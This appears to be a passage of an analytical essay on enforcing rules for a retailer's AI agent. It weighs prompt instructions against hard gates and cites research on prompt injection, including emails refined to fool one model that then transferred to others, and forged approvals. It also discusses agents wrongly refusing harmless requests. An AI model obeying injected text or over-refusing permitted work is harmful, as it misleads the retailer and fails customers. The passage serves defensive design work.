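Removing the agent's ability to send anything outside the company would reduce the loss by that route to zero, but staff would then have to write its useful emails to suppliers and couriers. If the agent sends 2,000 of these a day and each would take $5 worth of staff time, removing the ability costs $10,000 a day. That is worth paying to avoid an expected loss of $50,000. If a better model has already reduced the loss to $5,000, it is not worth paying unless the retailer thinks a new attack method is likely.

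The formula treats α, σ and λ as separate, but in practice they affect one another. When someone publishes a working attack, more people try it and more of them succeed. An agent that can leak only one record is also a less attractive target.

The bound also leaves out errors on good-faith requests, where a better prompt can help most. Suppose 10,000 customers a day ask in good faith for refunds that rule (a) forbids, and the agent wrongly pays 1% of them, overpaying by an average of $200 each time. The retailer loses $20,000 a day without any attacker. If an afternoon's work on the prompt halves that error rate, it saves $10,000 a day. A gate would save nearly all of the $20,000 but take longer to build.

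### Matching the control to the rule

Baracaldo's framework rates each rule on how precisely it is defined and how firmly the chosen mechanism enforces it, without estimating any probabilities. A ban on listed words is precise, and a text search enforces it firmly. "Prevent hateful speech" is vague, so a trained classifier is a reasonable choice even though it makes mistakes. Some tools fall in between. They divide a complex instruction into small steps, check each result and repeat the steps that fail.

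Baracaldo warns deployers against leaving a precise rule to the prompt ("Pretty Please" enforcement) when a firm mechanism exists. The main example is Replit's deleted database, which ordinary access control could have protected.

Baracaldo also counts a model with rules in its prompt as one layer of defence, even after extra training, and compares it to a doughnut with a hole that training can shrink but so far cannot close. A second layer has to be a separate component.

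The framework does not account for how much harm a violation does. In one of Baracaldo's examples, a prompt tells an agent never to share personal data and to use markdown, a simple way of formatting text. A program could check the formatting, so the framework would favour firm enforcement of both instructions where possible. But a badly formatted reply does almost no harm, and the retailer could leave that rule to the prompt. A rule's precision determines which controls are available, but they are worth building only if the expected loss from violations is large enough.

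For the retailer's four rules, the two considerations together suggest the following.

| Rule | How precise | Main control | What the prompt still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) No refund above $500 without approval | Precise | A gate that reads the approval record, or a credential limited to $500 per order | Tells the agent to ask a manager before promising money |
| (b) No customer record outside the company | Precise about recipients, vague about content | No outside email, and access only to the logged-in customer's record | Tells the agent which details to leave out of its replies |
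| (c) No dangerous advice | Vague | A filter on replies, with staff answering questions about known hazards | Carries most of the rule, supported by daily review |
| (d) No flattery | Vague | No firm control exists | Carries the whole rule, supported by a weekly sample |

The retailer should therefore begin its month of engineering with rules (a) and (b), where a few days' work can make the worst violations impossible. After that, rewording those two rules would achieve little. The retailer should spend the remaining time on rule (c), because no gate can enforce it and breaking it could cause the most serious harm.

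### Objections

The strongest reason to leave more to the prompt is that models are improving. A lower σ reduces the expected loss, just as a lower λ does. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) introduced the IH-Challenge training data, and the best models of 2026 resist known attacks far better than their predecessors.

Wang, Li and Tian reply that two problems will remain however capable models become. A prompt may lack facts about the user that determine whether an action is acceptable, and an attack that fools one model may also fool the model guarding it. They are right about missing facts, but a gate has the same problem until someone records those facts. Their point about guards is weaker. They argue that opportunities for attack grow with capability, but measured attack success rates have mostly fallen.

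A better reason for caution is that attacks can spread from one model to another. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian repeatedly rewrote emails to find ones that fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6, then sent the best ones unchanged to other models. The emails worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. One attacker's work could therefore raise σ for many companies. If the retailer responds to a better model by giving it more powers, λ also rises while σ falls.

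**Isolation blocks legitimate requests.** Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that if no outside text can influence an agent's actions, the agent will ignore real approvals along with forged ones. The losses can be large. With the NOMOS gate, the agent completed only about one in seven Slack tasks.

A separate approval record solves this for rule (a). For an assistant that handles all of someone's email, a written instruction may be the only practical control. It can work well when nobody is attacking. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told agents that external messages needed sign-off, violations fell sharply, and the agents still carried out most of the authorised requests. But the same instruction would give an attacker a reason to forge a sign-off.

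**Gates cannot enforce vague rules.** A deployer can replace a vague rule with a precise one, but that changes the rule. If the retailer's agent refuses every question that mentions an oven, it will give no dangerous advice about ovens, but it will also fail the customer who smells gas and needs to know how to turn off the supply. Vague rules, such as one against excessive agreement, can be important. Baracaldo warns that excessive agreement by chatbots can endanger lives. A company that moved all its effort to gates would neglect such rules.

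**Exact enforcement does not fix a bad rule.** Amer and colleagues stress that compliance with a policy does not establish safety, because the policy may be wrong and blocking something can also do harm. Baracaldo describes a rule against sending email that conflicts with an agent's duty to alert an emergency contact when a user is at risk of self-harm. A model might recognise the emergency and make an exception, but a gate that enforces the email rule will block the message every time.

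Hospitals handle this problem with "break-the-glass" rules, which Baracaldo also describes. An emergency doctor who is not a patient's usual physician may open the patient's chart, although the normal rule forbids it. The retailer could similarly let staff override a gate, as long as the agent cannot trigger the override itself and someone reviews each use. This restores some human judgement, but attackers may then try to deceive the staff.

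### What official bodies and companies advise

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published advice by David C that describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into using its permissions for them. Programmers can usually fix this in ordinary software, but David C argues that they cannot fully fix it in a language model.

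David C therefore recommends concentrating on safeguards that don't use a language model and that limit what the system can do. Developers should assume that an attacker could directly use every tool the model can call. One simple rule is to reduce the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. If the remaining risk is intolerable, the task may not suit a language model. David C also supports methods that only make injection harder, such as marking outside text as data, but warns buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

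OpenAI takes a similar position. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported the company's view that prompt injection attacks on AI browsers may never be fully "solved". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some customers to deceive the worker, so separate systems limit the refunds any customer can receive. The company recommends placing the same controls on an agent that a person in the same job would face.

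OpenAI still relies on training. It reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the agent to refuse. When an attack gets the agent to send out information from a conversation, a separate mechanism called Safe Url is meant to detect this and either block the transfer or ask the user. OpenAI also expects that a sufficiently intelligent model will resist manipulation better than a person, but says that using one will not always be feasible or worth the cost. Because OpenAI sells these models, its admission that they need outside limits is stronger evidence than its praise for their training.

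The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a widely used list of the main software risks. OWASP (2026) updated the list's version for language models in August. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection ranked first and "excessive agency", the risk of giving a system more power than it needs, ranked third. Excessive agency had ranked sixth in 2025.

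The ranking mainly records expert opinion. Cyber Security News reports that practitioners' votes counted for about 75% of it and data from 7,714 incidents for about 25%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that relatively few of the recorded incidents involved prompt injection. This could mean that α or σ is small in practice, or that victims often fail to notice or report attacks. A retailer can't get values for the formula from either the ranking or the incident count.

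### What products do

Prompt-level rules remain common in commercial agents. Wang, Li and Tian studied the public documents of 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found 14 policy layers, or places where someone can write rules for the agent. By their count, five of the 14 relied on the model to follow the rules. The exact number is doubtful, because they name only four examples and two of those do not appear in their table of products. None of the 13 academic proposals they reviewed relied on the model's compliance.

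The clearest examples are CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and the rules files in Cursor. Both products also have harder controls. Claude Code, for instance, can block listed commands and run in a sandbox. So the survey does not show that five products lack other protection.

Ordinary users mostly write rules in plain language, which the model may or may not follow, while developers and administrators can set rules that a program enforces. Automatically translating plain-language rules into enforceable ones could narrow this gap, but Wang, Li and Tian cite a system whose generated rules covered only about 71% of the necessary constraints. For users without a programmer, moving effort away from the prompt may mean choosing a product with safer default permissions.

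### How to word a requirement

If a contract requires that "the agent shall never give dangerous advice", no supplier can guarantee compliance by inspecting replies, and no buyer can verify it. A tolerated error rate, as Amer and colleagues recommend, suits such a rule better. "Never" is still appropriate for a listed action that a gate can intercept.

The retailer's contract with a supplier could therefore contain clauses like these:

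- **Actions.** No credential available to the agent shall permit refunds above $500 in total on one order without an approval that the agent cannot create.
- **Ordinary use.** In a random sample of last quarter's conversations, reviewers shall find dangerous advice at a rate below one reply in 1,000, with 95% confidence.
- **Attack.** Testers who know the defences may make 1,000 attempts in each of 50 agreed scenarios, and shall obtain dangerous advice in no more than two scenarios.
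- **Wrongful refusals.** The agent shall refuse no more than 2% of harmless requests in the same sample of conversations.
- **Responsibility.** A named manager shall review reported errors and may suspend the agent.

A buyer can test the clause on actions without the model by attempting a forbidden refund with the agent's credentials. Testing the clause on ordinary use requires about 3,000 reviewed replies with no failure. A limit of one in 100,000 would require about 300,000, so the parties should not agree on a rate they cannot afford to test. Without the clause on wrongful refusals, a supplier could meet the other limits by making the agent refuse almost everything.

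Amer and colleagues also want suppliers to distinguish between what they have proved, what they have measured and what they only expect. A promise that a person will approve risky actions is adequate only if that person has the information, time and authority to refuse.

A regulator would struggle to set a single acceptable error rate, because the same rate may be trivial for a shop and disastrous for a hospital. It could instead require each deployer to list the actions that would cause serious or irreversible harm, and to show what prevents each one if the model ignores its prompt. It could also require deployers to publish measured error rates for rules that only a model can apply, and to repeat the tests whenever they change the model, the prompt or the agent's permissions.
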